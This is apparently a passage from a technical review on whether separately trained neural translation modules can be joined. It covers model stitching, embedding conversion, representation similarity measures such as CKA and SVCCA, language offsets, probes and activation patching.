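Incremental training lets a new module adapt to a frozen one. If both modules are already trained, developers can freeze them and train only a small connection between them. Developers can also set the form of the encoder's output before training any modules.

### Retraining only the attention

Firat and colleagues learned the connection between their Spanish encoder and French decoder by retraining a copy of the attention component. To make the training data, they took French–English sentence pairs, translated the English side into Spanish with their own model, and discarded the English.

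For each output word, the attention in this model computes

c = U(a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ) + b,

where the sum in brackets is the usual weighted sum of the Spanish vectors, U is a matrix and b is a vector of constants. Retraining can change U and b, which converts the Spanish vectors to other coordinates. It can also change how the model chooses the weights, so this repair is somewhat more powerful than a linear map.

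| Sentence pairs | Attention retrained on machine-made pairs | Attention retrained on true pairs | Dedicated model trained on true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.12 | not given |
| 10,000 | 10.14 | 8.18 | not given |
| 100,000 | 15.41 | 15.80 | 10.43 |
| 1 million | 17.61 | 19.97 | 20.35 |

With 10,000 machine-made pairs, the repaired model scored about as well as a dedicated model trained on 100,000 true pairs, so most of its ability must have come from the frozen modules. With a million true pairs, the dedicated model was slightly ahead. A good score at that scale is only weak evidence about the frozen modules, because that much data is enough to learn the translation from scratch. None of the repaired models translating directly reached the score of 20.4 achieved by pivoting through English.

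Machine-made pairs worked better than true ones when only a small number were used. Firat and colleagues suspect that the machine-made pairs are easier to learn from because they reflect what the model has already learned.

Retraining the attention also improved the score when the French decoder received a Spanish sentence together with its English translation. Before retraining, adding the Spanish had roughly halved the score, to 10.4. After retraining on only 1,000 machine-made pairs, the combination scored 19.43, although direct translation still scored only 0.47. The Spanish vectors had apparently stopped interfering with translation before they became useful. Firat and colleagues write that 1,000 pairs were enough for this method to beat pivoting, but their figures show that it took 10,000, which gave a score of 20.72.

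### Fitting a linear map to sentence averages

Kim and colleagues tried to connect modules from two independent models, using only data that each model could have trained on. For French to German, their method works as follows.

1. Run French sentences through the encoder of the French-to-English model.
2. Run the English translations through the encoder of the English-to-German model.
3. Average the token vectors of each sentence. This gives a French vector s and an English vector p for each pair.
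4. Find the matrix M that brings Ms as close as possible to p.
5. Multiply every token vector from the French encoder by M before it reaches the German decoder.

Step 4 uses least squares to find the matrix M that minimises the sum of ‖Msᵢ − pᵢ‖² over all sentence pairs. If the French averages are the columns of a matrix S and the English averages are the columns of P, the solution is M = PSᵀ(SSᵀ)⁻¹, provided the inverse exists.

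Kim and colleagues point out that the problem also has a simple solution if M must be orthogonal, meaning it can rotate and reflect vectors but not stretch them. This version is called the *Procrustes problem*. A standard decomposition gives PSᵀ = AΣBᵀ, where A and B are orthogonal and Σ has non-zero numbers only on its diagonal. The best map is then M = ABᵀ.

The map did not make direct translation work, but it helped a little when the researchers then trained the joined model on real sentence pairs. With the map, German to Czech scored 18.7 instead of 18.0, and French to German 19.1 instead of 18.7. A randomly initialized linear layer in the same place scored 18.2 for German to Czech, so fitting the map accounts for about 0.5 of the 0.7-point gain. With much more training data, the map added 0.6 points for German to Czech and nothing for French to German.

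Kim and colleagues do not explain why direct translation still failed. One likely reason is that they fitted the map to sentence averages but applied it to individual tokens. A linear map that is right for every token is also right for the averages, because averaging the mapped vectors gives the same result as mapping their average. But a map can be right for the averages and still be wrong for individual tokens.

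Suppose each token's vector has two numbers. The first gives the topic of the sentence, and the second marks the word as subject or verb. The two encoders mark these roles in opposite ways.

| | Subject | Verb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| French encoder, "Marie dort" | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) |
| English encoder, "Marie sleeps" | (3, −1) | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |

The averages already match, so a map that changes nothing has an error of zero. But it gives the German decoder a subject marked as a verb and a verb marked as a subject. The correct map flips the sign of the second number, and its error on the averages is also zero, so fitting M to the averages does not determine which map is correct. Requiring M to be orthogonal does not help, because both maps are orthogonal.

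Real sentences vary more, so their averages contain some information about such differences between words, but less than the tokens do. A map that handles one token at a time also cannot merge or split tokens. For example, French "ne … pas" usually corresponds to the single English word "not".

Fitting the map to the vectors of matching words, instead of whole sentences, would show whether averaging was the problem. Kim and colleagues replaced the linear map with a small two-layer network and found no improvement, but they describe this as a variant of the same method, so the result does not show whether averaging was at fault.

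The contrast with the Spanish–French repair may also have other causes. Firat and colleagues trained their connection on the French decoder's errors at each word, and their modules came from one jointly trained system. So Kim and colleagues' result does not show that the vectors of independent models differ by more than a linear map.

### Model stitching

Both experiments resemble *model stitching*, a method for comparing two trained networks. Researchers join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small connector, and train only that connector. If the joined network works well, they conclude that the two networks represent their input in similar ways.

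Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the *stitching penalty* as

min L(B ∘ s ∘ A) − L(B₀).

Here A is the front of the first network, B is the back of the second, s is the connector, B₀ is the complete second network, and L is the error on the task. The minimum is over all connectors the researchers allow. If they allow only reorderings of the coordinates, the penalty excludes only differences in order. If they allow all linear maps, it excludes any linear change of coordinates, including the rotations that make a direct swap fail.

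Bansal and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers but did not test language models. They could join two networks at any layer when the networks had been trained from different random starting weights, with at most about three percentage points of extra error. Joining a network trained with labels to one trained without them added at most about five points. When they replaced the early layers of a network with those from one trained on more images, the network improved.

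The connector might learn the task itself. To guard against this, Bansal and colleagues kept it simple and also tested it by joining a front with random weights to a trained back. The combined network performed much worse, especially when joined at later layers, so the connector could not do the task alone. When they trained the whole back of the network instead of a small connector, good results no longer distinguished a trained front from a random one. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes using random networks to measure unwanted learning.

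In translation, the equivalent control would be an untrained encoder with the same connector. This control is useful even when the connector is linear, because a linear map can send any 512 linearly independent 512-dimensional vectors to any 512 targets. It could therefore learn a small dictionary from the training pairs even if the encoder had learned nothing. Firat and colleagues report no such control, though their comparison with dedicated models partly makes up for this.

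### When stitching misleads

Later work found that a simple connector and a random-network control are not always enough. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compared two ways to train the connector. *Task loss matching* adjusts it until the joined network gives correct answers, much as Firat and colleagues did. *Direct matching* makes the connector's output as close as possible to the vectors the second network normally produces at that point, as Kim and colleagues did with averages.

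The researchers trained ten image classifiers for each of two designs and checked whether each method rated a layer as most similar to itself. They joined each layer of a network to every layer of the same network and noted which pairing worked best.

| Method | ResNet: same layer found | Vision Transformer: same layer found |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% |
| Direct matching | 100% | 100% |

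Task loss matching failed this very easy test even though its training started from the direct matching solution. According to Balogh and Jelasity, it failed because the connector learns to produce vectors that are unlike those the second network normally receives but that happen to trigger the right answers.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, joined two networks that could not have been representing the same things. They trained one to recognise plain patches of colour and the other to recognise handwritten digits in grey. They then assigned each colour to a digit and trained a connector from the colour network to the digit network, using only the patches. The joined network gave the assigned digit every time, whereas the digit network scored 99% on its own task.

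Smith and colleagues also joined the front of a network for photographs to the back of one for birdsong. When joined at the last layer, the combined network sorted photographs into ten classes with 88.4% accuracy, above the 78.0% that the birdsong network achieved on birdsong. When the networks were joined at the earliest layer, accuracy was only 15.4%. Even random noise worked in place of a front network, as long as it formed a separate cluster for each class. When the researchers spread the clusters out so that they overlapped more, accuracy fell.

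These classifiers make the connector's task easy, because it only has to send each cluster to a region that the second network assigns to the right class. A translation decoder has to produce a different word sequence for almost every input, and a small connector cannot store all those sequences. The Spanish–French results are therefore harder to attribute to the connector alone, particularly the score of 10.14 from only 10,000 pairs.

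But complex output is not enough by itself. Smith and colleagues joined an encoder for pictures of clothing to a decoder for handwritten digits, and the combined model turned the pictures into recognisable digits. The connector had learned an arbitrary pairing between clothes and digits. Fluent French from a repaired model would be equally weak evidence without a check that it correctly translates sentences the connector was not trained on.

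*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes these misleading results to the fact that standard stitching does not test which input differences each network ignores. It says task loss matching may be too forgiving, while direct matching may be too strict because it also penalises differences that the later layers do not use. Its alternative trains the connector so that the later layers, up to the second-last, behave as they do in the original network. For French to German, this would mean comparing the German decoder's internal vectors for converted French with its vectors for the English translation.

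### Converting embeddings without paired texts

A connector trained on matching pairs can learn from them how two models' representations correspond. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that learns without such pairs. It converts *embeddings*, which are single vectors that represent whole texts, from one model's form to another's. It is trained on two collections of embeddings, one from each model, with no texts in common.

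Small networks convert each model's embeddings into a common form and back out again. Their training combines several requirements:

- A discriminator should be unable to tell converted embeddings from the target model's own.
- An embedding that goes into the common form and back should return almost unchanged, and so should one that goes to the other model's form and back.
- Two texts that are close together before conversion should be close together afterwards.

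The last requirement uses dot products between embeddings, which rotations leave unchanged. All these requirements matter. When Jha and colleagues removed the requirement on distances between texts or the one on the round trip between models, the converted embeddings no longer matched the right texts.

The table shows results for converting from GTE, an embedding model built on the BERT network. GTR comes from a different network family, and CLIP was trained partly on images. A match is correct if the target model's embedding nearest to the converted one is of the same text.

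| Target model | Test texts | Candidates | Average cosine similarity | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 0.75 | 91% |
| GTR | Tweets | 800 | 0.71 | 95% |
| GTR | Medical records | 8,192 | 0.69 | 12% |
| CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 0.62 | 0% |

Without conversion, the similarity between GTE and GTR embeddings of the first set of texts was 0.04, and none of the matches were correct. So the two models had arranged the texts similarly, but in different coordinates. This is better evidence of unprompted agreement than a connector trained on pairs can give. However, the agreement is between embedding models. Jha and colleagues assumed that both collections were in the same known language and did not compare encoders trained on different languages.

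The method worked nearly as well with 50,000 GTE embeddings as with a million, but hardly at all with 10,000. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) is a later version that uses linear transformations.

Jha and colleagues generated text from converted embeddings, using an existing method for reconstructing a text from its vector. They tested it on 50 company emails and used GPT-4o to judge whether each reconstruction revealed information from the original. For the best pairs of models, up to 80% of the reconstructions passed. But a reconstruction could pass without being a translation or even a good paraphrase. One email that began "The following expense report is ready for approval" came back as a phrase about an upcoming expense statement, which kept the topic but lost the fact that the report was ready for approval.

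Finding the right text among 8,192 requires only that its vector be closer than the others. A decoder needs finer detail to write "asleep" instead of "awake", and vec2vec has not been shown to preserve that detail.

### Describing vectors by their similarities

Instead of converting vectors afterwards, developers can train the receiving module on a form that does not depend on the encoder's coordinates. Moschella and colleagues did this by replacing each vector e with its cosine similarities to the vectors of their fixed examples, which they call *anchors*:

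r = (cos(e, e₁), cos(e, e₂), …, cos(e, eₖ)).

The earlier example of a 90-degree rotation shows why this works. Encoder A represents "the cat is awake" as (1, −1). With anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the similarities are 0.71 and −0.71. Encoder B represents the sentence as (1, 1) and the same two anchors as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The similarities are the same, so a module that receives only these two numbers can work with either encoder.

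Cosine similarity is unaffected by rotations, reflections and changes of scale, but not by shifts or other distortions. For image autoencoders, the method cut the average error of swapped encoder-decoder pairs by more than 90%, to 8.16. But it raised the error of pairs that had trained together from 1.58 to 2.78. On the hardest of the four image datasets, the swapped pairs' error was still 18.03, compared with 3.50 for pairs trained together.

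Encoders for different languages need anchors that are translations of one another, so joining them requires some parallel data. The anchors do not have to resemble the texts in the task. In the test on product reviews, anchors from Wikipedia gave scores of 78.5 for Spanish, 70.4 for French and 66.3 for Japanese. Translated reviews, which were the anchors for the scores reported earlier, worked better for Spanish and French but slightly worse for Japanese.

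These results show that separately trained encoders place texts in similar relative positions. But the classifier or image decoder had to train on the similarities from the start, so the results do not show that finished modules fit together. Moschella and colleagues also did not generate text. Their classifier received one description for each review, whereas a translation decoder normally needs a vector for every token.

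### One agreed vector per sentence

Another kind of interface keeps a single vector per sentence, but decoders learn to generate text from it. Researchers at Meta built two such systems, T-Modules in 2022 and SONAR in 2023.

T-Modules starts with a finished English sentence encoder, the *teacher*. To add a language, developers train a new encoder, the *student*, to reproduce the teacher's vectors. If x is a sentence in the new language and y is its English translation, the student minimises

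‖Student(x) − Teacher(y)‖².

The student does not need a decoder during this step. Developers can train decoders separately to write text from the same kind of vector, then combine any encoder with any decoder. The input can also be speech. SONAR's speech encoders learned from transcribed recordings to match the vectors of its text encoder. With SONAR's decoder, which covers 200 languages, they can translate speech without having trained on speech paired with translations.

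Minimising the distance between the student's vectors and the teacher's avoids the collapse that Escolano and colleagues encountered when they minimised the distance between two trainable encoders. Because the teacher is frozen, the student cannot reduce the distance by shrinking both sets of vectors. The distance loss also penalises errors in every direction, whereas training a new encoder through a frozen English decoder barely corrects errors in directions that have little effect on the decoder's output.

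Kim and colleagues also matched one vector per sentence, but their decoder still used the separate token vectors, which the fit did not directly control. In T-Modules and SONAR, the decoder receives only the matched vector from the encoder.

The choice of teacher model limits what information the interface can carry. An English teacher model gives a French sentence with "tu" and one with "vous" the same target vector if their English translations are the same, so a student that matches its teacher closely loses the distinction.

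Meta's Large Concept Model, released in 2024, uses the same interface. It predicts the SONAR vector of a text's next sentence, while SONAR's encoder and decoder stay frozen.

### Probabilities over a fixed vocabulary

The interface can also consist of words. In *LegoNN*, Dalmia, Okhonko and colleagues (2022) trained encoders to output probabilities over a fixed list of target-language tokens at each position. A German-to-English encoder therefore produces a rough English draft, with several candidates at each position, and the decoder turns it into a finished sentence.

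The encoder learns this through an extra loss called *connectionist temporal classification*, or CTC. At each position, the encoder gives a probability to every token and to a blank. Merging repeated tokens and then removing the blanks turns a sequence such as "the, the, blank, cat, sleeps" into "the cat sleeps". The loss is low if the sequences that reduce to the correct translation have a high total probability. There must be enough positions for all the output tokens, so the translation encoders produce two positions for each input token.

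In the version that worked best across tasks, the decoder converts the probabilities back into vectors by taking a weighted average. If a position has a probability of 0.7 for "asleep" and 0.3 for "sleeping", the decoder starts from 0.7 times the vector for "asleep" plus 0.3 times the vector for "sleeping". A few more layers then combine information across positions.

Dalmia and colleagues joined decoders from German-to-English models to encoders for other tasks, with no further training. One encoder translated from Romanian, and another recognised English speech from the European Parliament. The word error rate in the last column measures mistakes in the transcript, so lower is better.

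| Arrangement | Romanian to English, BLEU | English speech, word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder alone | 30.7 | 19.5% |
| New encoder with reused decoder | 35.0 | 18.4% |
| The same, after further joint training | 35.5 | 16.1% |
| Ordinary model trained for the task | 34.0 | 18.4% |

The reused decoder did at least as well as one trained for the task. It had the advantage of being trained on 7.4 million German–English sentence pairs, while the Romanian–English data contained only 610,000. The first row shows that the encoder's draft already scored 30.7 before any decoder improved it. A second version of the interface, which passed on only a ranked list of likely tokens, was less reliable, at 33.0 BLEU and a 22.8% error rate.

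Compatibility again lowered the score. A complete LegoNN model scored 27.5 from English to German, compared with 28.3 for an ordinary model. The agreed interface also had to cover future uses, so for the Romanian experiment the researchers built one vocabulary of 41,000 tokens from the German–English and Romanian–English texts together.

LegoNN does not provide an interlingua. A Romanian encoder that produces English drafts cannot work with a French decoder that takes French drafts as input, so translation between all pairs of N languages would still require N(N − 1) encoders. Developers could use English drafts for every target language, but that would be a form of pivoting through English, with several candidate words at each position instead of one.

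Dalmia and colleagues also tested whether modules could be swapped without the CTC loss. An English-to-German model trained with the loss scored 29.2, and 28.7 after its encoder was replaced with one from another model. They then trained models without the CTC loss or the component that adjusts the number of positions. The complete model still scored 29.2, but the score after a swap was 0.0. These encoders also produced probabilities over the fixed vocabulary, but training did not require the probability of "cat" to be related to the word's meaning, so each encoder and decoder pair could use the tokens in its own way.

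## Comparing representations without swapping modules

Joining modules tests whether one can use the other's output. Researchers can also run parallel sentences through two encoders and compare the vectors directly. This needs no decoder, so it takes little enough computation to apply to a hundred languages. But every measure of similarity ignores some differences that affect a decoder's output or penalises some that don't.

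### What each measure ignores

*Cosine similarity*, the measure that Lyu and colleagues used, does not depend on the lengths of the two vectors and is 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus this value. A high cosine similarity means little by itself, because vectors that share a large component are all similar to each other by this measure. For example, adding (10, 10) to both (1, 1) and (−1, 1) raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.995. The gap in similarity between translation pairs and unrelated sentence pairs is more informative.

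For each sentence, *retrieval* finds the nearest vector among all the test sentences in the other language. The score is how often that vector belongs to the translation. A model can score 100% even when translations are far apart, as long as all the wrong sentences are farther away.

Unlike cosine similarity and retrieval, *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) does not assume that the two encoders use the same coordinates. It finds weighted sums of each encoder's coordinates that correlate most strongly across the test sentences, then averages the correlations. A variant called SVCCA first discards the directions in which the vectors vary least.

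*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) for comparing neural networks.

1. Subtract each encoder's average vector from all its vectors.
2. For each encoder, compute the dot product of every pair of sentences. This gives a table of how similar the sentences are to one another.
3. Treat the two tables as two long vectors and compute the cosine between them.

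If the rows of X and Y are the two encoders' centred vectors for the same sentences, the result is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The table shows what happens to each measure when only one encoder's vectors change.

| Change to one encoder's vectors | Cosine and retrieval | CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
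| Adding the same vector to all of them | can change | no change | no change |
| Multiplying all of them by 2 | no change | no change | no change |
| Rotating all of them | can change | no change | no change |
| Stretching them along one direction | can change | can change | no change |

SVCCA behaves like CCA if its first step keeps the same directions. The correlation distance that Escolano and colleagues used as a training loss changes under rotation but not under shifts or rescaling.

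Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure should be unaffected by rotation but not by stretching, because the vectors of networks trained from different random starting weights tend to vary most in the same directions. In their tests, CKA matched the corresponding layers of such networks, but CCA and SVCCA did not. They also proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear map is useless when the vectors have at least as many numbers as there are test examples. With 512 numbers per vector and 500 sentences, CCA would give almost any two encoders a perfect score.

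### A perfect score with four wrong translations

In the earlier example of a 90-degree rotation, encoders A and B get a perfect score even though swapping them fails completely. Their vectors for the four sentences already average to zero.

| Sentence | Encoder A | Encoder B | Cosine | Nearest B vector to A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is asleep | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0 | The cat is awake |
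| The cat is awake | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 | The dog is awake |
| The dog is asleep | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 0 | The cat is asleep |
| The dog is awake | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 | The dog is asleep |

Within either encoder, the dot product is 2 for a sentence with itself, 0 for two sentences that differ only in the animal or only in its state, and −2 for two that differ in both. The two tables of dot products are identical, so CKA is 1. The formula gives the same result, since XᵀX and YᵀY each contain two 4s and two 0s, YᵀX contains a 4, a −4 and two 0s, and 32/(√32 × √32) = 1. CCA is also 1. Yet encoder A with decoder B gets all four translations wrong. Cosine similarity and retrieval both score zero, so in this case they correctly indicate that the swap fails.

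Cosine similarity can also be too strict. Suppose one encoder gives (1, 1, 0) for a sentence and another gives (1, 1, 5), and the decoder ignores the third number. The decoder produces the same translation from both vectors, even though their cosine similarity is only 0.27.

CKA can be too strict as well. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, joined image classifiers with a linear connector. As they trained the connector, the joined network improved, but the CKA between the converted vectors and the second network's own vectors fell. They also joined a network to itself and trained the connector to lower CKA without losing accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of about 0.9 for their ordinary joined networks, and accuracy hardly changed. One network may therefore still be able to use another's vectors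 when their CKA is 0.7.

Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. Bansal and colleagues point out that it is hard to say how a CKA of 0.9 differs from one of 0.8. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), the distance left between two representations after rotating one to best match the other often tracks differences in behaviour better than CKA does, but no measure is consistently best.

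The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compared English sentences with their Italian translations inside the language model DeepSeek-V3. CKA and two measures based on which sentences lie near each other all peaked in the middle layers. But when the researchers joined the vectors of the last 20 tokens end to end, CKA also showed very high similarity in the earliest layers, where the other two measures showed little.

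### Similarity in a model for 103 languages

In *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) applied SVCCA to a shared Transformer trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs between English and 102 other languages. They took about 3,000 sentences available in every language, averaged each sentence's token vectors and compared the languages layer by layer.

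When the model translated into English, the representations of the source languages became more similar towards the top of the encoder but remained "far from perfectly aligned". *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) puts the SVCCA scores at about 0.5 to 0.6. SVCCA accounts for linear transformations, so an offset or a rotation cannot explain the imperfect alignment.

The SVCCA score could be too low or too high. SVCCA gives equal weight to every direction it keeps, so noisy minor directions can lower the score. Chance correlations raise it. If the first step keeps 500 directions, two sets of random vectors for 3,000 sentences have an average squared correlation of 500/3,000, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.4.

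By contrast, encodings of the same English sentence with different target-language tags grew less similar towards the top of the encoder. The encoder apparently begins to adapt the encoding to the target language, so the sentence does not have the single encoding that an interlingua would need.

The languages clustered mainly by family. Serbian and Croatian are closely related but use different alphabets in these data. They were each other's nearest neighbours even in the starting vectors, and their representations almost coincided at the top of the encoder. Tests on related languages, such as the Slavic ones in *MultiSlav*, are therefore a favourable case for zero-shot translation.

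Kudugunta and colleagues also trained the finished model further on single language pairs. The languages whose encodings changed most, as measured by SVCCA, lost the most translation quality. This links similarity to quality, but the similarity is between one language's encodings before and after the extra training, not between the encodings of different languages. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* criticises this line of work for studying representations largely without connecting them to how much languages help one another.

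### Removing the language offset

*How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2019) proposed that a sentence's vector is the sum of a part for its meaning and a part for its language, and that the language part, or offset, is about the same for every sentence in that language. If so, averaging the vectors of many sentences in a language gives an estimate of its offset, and subtracting that average from each vector should bring translations closer together.

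A year later, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) tested this more fully in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, using mBERT and XLM-R, two encoders trained to guess missing words in about 100 languages, not to translate. The table shows how often retrieval found a sentence's translation among 3,000 candidates, averaged over 30 pairings of six languages.

| Encoder | Unchanged vectors | Language means removed | Learned linear map |
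|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word vectors, aligned with dictionaries | 11.3% | 49.6% | 65.0% |
| mBERT | 77.6% | 83.8% | 98.3% |
| mBERT after further training on grammar | 31.4% | 56.4% | 90.6% |
| XLM-R | 88.3% | 92.3% | 99.6% |

Removing the means corrected about 28% of mBERT's errors and 34% of XLM-R's. A linear map, fitted on 500 to 3,000 sentence pairs per language pair, corrected nearly all the errors. The offset is therefore real but accounts for the smaller part of the mismatch. The third row shows that vectors can keep their information while their form changes. Training on grammar more than halved direct retrieval, but a linear map recovered most of the loss.

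Removing the means also left most of the information about language in place. A linear classifier using mBERT's averaged vectors identified which of 73 languages a sentence was in 96.0% of the time before the subtraction and 85.3% after it. The 2019 paper had reported a much larger fall, from 91.9% to 28.5%, so the later figures support a weaker claim about the offset. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly finds that, in language models, sets of directions computed from language means or from differences between translations do not contain all the information about language.

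Near-perfect retrieval requires only a rough match in meaning. Libovický and colleagues also tested whether the cosine distance between an English sentence and its machine translation into German predicted how much a human editor had to correct. For XLM-R, the correlation was 0.001 with the means removed and 0.190 with the linear map. A small network trained to predict the amount of editing from the English sentence alone reached 0.388. So comparing vectors nearly always finds the right translation among 3,000 sentences but reveals very little about whether a given translation contains errors, and a decoder has to get those details right.

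*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) studied the offset in XLM-R for 88 languages. For each language, they computed the mean vector and the main directions in which its token vectors vary, typically 335 out of 768. Restricting a language's vectors to its own directions only slightly worsened the model's predictions of missing words, while using another language's mean and directions worsened them a lot. Using the other language's directions but keeping the original mean worsened them only moderately in the middle layers, so much of the difference lay in the means.

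With the means removed, the typical difference between two languages in layers 6 to 11 was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees, or a stretch by a factor of less than 1.6. These small differences don't establish a common representation, because the comparison covers only the overall shape of each language's cloud of vectors, not where each sentence lies within it. Encoders A and B, for example, have identical clouds, so they would differ by zero degrees on this measure.

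Chang and colleagues also showed that the offset affects output. They shifted one language's vectors by the difference between the two means and restricted them to the other language's directions. The share of predicted tokens from the other language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, and the share from the original language's vocabulary fell from 75% to 21%. However, they did not check whether the new words had the right meaning. In plots, the offset can also separate two languages whose sentences are otherwise arranged in the same way.

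Researchers could run a similar test on swapped translation modules by replacing the mean of the new encoder's outputs with the mean from an encoder the decoder was trained with. If BLEU recovered, the main obstacle was a constant offset between the two encoders' outputs.

### A classifier trained on English encodings

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a network's internal vectors as input. Escolano and colleagues used one in 2022 to compare the encoders of their language-specific system. The probe's task was *natural language inference*, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing gives 33.3% accuracy.

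They froze the English encoder, averaged its token vectors into one vector per sentence, and trained a classifier on about 430,000 English sentence pairs. The classifier received the two sentence vectors u and v, their absolute difference |u − v| and their coordinate-wise product u∗v. They then tested the same classifier, without further training, on German, Spanish, French and Russian sentences, each encoded by its own language's encoder. This is a kind of module swap in which a classifier replaces the decoder. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

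| Language | Separate encoders, layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 (top) | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.50 | 58.82 | 59.52 | 59.96 |
| German | 43.42 | 51.83 | 54.49 | 62.15 |
| Spanish | 45.60 | 55.06 | 55.71 | 60.59 |
| French | 44.90 | 57.36 | 54.81 | 60.60 |
| Russian | 36.10 | 43.80 | 38.94 | 55.98 |

The classifier was trained on English, so the English score is a better ceiling than 100%. At the top layer, the German, Spanish and French encoders kept 81% to 85% of the English encoder's advantage over guessing. The Russian encoder, which the researchers added later with the English modules frozen, kept only 21%, whereas Russian kept 85% in the shared model.

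Yet the separate modules translated Russian into English better than the shared model, by 2.9 BLEU. They scored lower in all six directions between Russian and German, Spanish or French, for which neither system had training data. Greater similarity therefore went with better zero-shot translation but not with better translation in the trained directions, as Escolano and colleagues also conclude.

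The English decoder translated well from the same Russian vectors, so the classifier's low score on them does not mean that the Russian encoder failed to capture meaning. The classifier may have relied on directions that the decoder does not use, or a constant offset in the Russian averages may have lowered its score. Training a second classifier on Russian vectors would show whether the information was present in another form. The higher score at layer 5 is puzzling because the decoder uses only the top layer. A gap of almost five points is too large to be sampling error with 5,000 test pairs.

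Two of the article's tables are inconsistent, and the mistake affects one of its conclusions. One gives the top-layer scores as 59.52 for English and 54.49 for German, as above, and the other reverses them. The order above is almost certainly right, because English leads at every lower layer and also led in the researchers' 2020 experiments. Escolano and colleagues say that German has the best probe results although translation between German and English is comparatively poor, and they take this as evidence that similarity and translation quality are unrelated. But for the separate encoders, German has the lowest score of the three original languages other than English. German does lead in the printed scores for the shared model, though the same swap may affect that column.

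Probe accuracy is not reliably linked to zero-shot translation quality either. When Escolano and colleagues (2020) froze some modules during joint training, probe accuracy rose for all five languages (for Russian, from 37.6% to 41.4%), but zero-shot translation got worse in five of the six directions. One system with a low probe score and poor zero-shot translation is therefore weak evidence that the two generally go together.

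### Transplanting internal states within one model

Similarity scores and probes show what vectors have in common, but not whether the network uses it. *Activation patching* tests this by copying an internal vector from one run of a network into another run and observing the output. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Llama 2 7B, a decoder-only language model with 32 layers.

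1. Give the model a German word for "book" to translate into Italian, after five examples of such translations. Save the vector of the prompt's last token at one layer.
2. Give the model a French word for "lemon" to translate into Chinese, again with examples. At the same layer, replace the last token's vector with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and see which word the model now considers most likely.

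| Layer of the replacement | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle rows, the transplant changed the language but not the concept. The model apparently determines the output language before it determines the word's meaning.

To change only the concept, Dumas and colleagues replaced the vectors at the word being translated, from a chosen layer to the top. The model then produced "book" in Chinese, as long as the replacement started no later than layer 15. When they used the average of the vectors for "book" from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, the correct Chinese word became more probable. Averaging should have blurred the concept if each language had its own incompatible representation of it. Averaging over different prompts in one language pair did not help,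 so the gain did not come merely from smoothing out noise.

Averaging across languages gave the same gain in several other models. The averaged vectors also worked for longer output. When the researchers inserted them into a prompt asking for a definition, the model's definitions matched the dictionary's about as well as those it wrote for the actual word, or better.

This is good evidence that the later layers can use vectors from several languages, but it doesn't prove that those vectors are the same. Firat and colleagues' English decoder also did better with averaged Spanish and French vectors, even though their French decoder couldn't use the Spanish encoder's vectors. Dumas and colleagues studied only simple concepts and noted that a word such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, might behave differently.

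*When Meanings Meet* (2026) later applied the method to a multilingual model during training. *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) transplanted English nouns between prompts and found, like Dumas and colleagues, that the replacement has to start in the early layers. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) added a control that compares a transplant from the same item in another language with one from a different item in that language. If both have the same effect, the transplant carried over information about the language but not about the content.

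A change in output language can also be mistaken for an improvement in reasoning. *Beyond Accuracy* points out that suppressing language-related directions can raise a model's accuracy just by moving its answers into English or Chinese. The intervention that gave the highest accuracy performed worse when the measure counted only correct answers in the language of the question.

All these transplants take place within one network, so they are much easier than swapping separately trained modules. The same weights produce the saved vector and process it afterwards, so both runs use the same coordinates. If an invertible map Q changed the vectors at that layer, it would change them in both runs, and the transplant would still work. Success therefore shows that a jointly trained network reuses its internal states across languages, but not that another network's states would work in their place.

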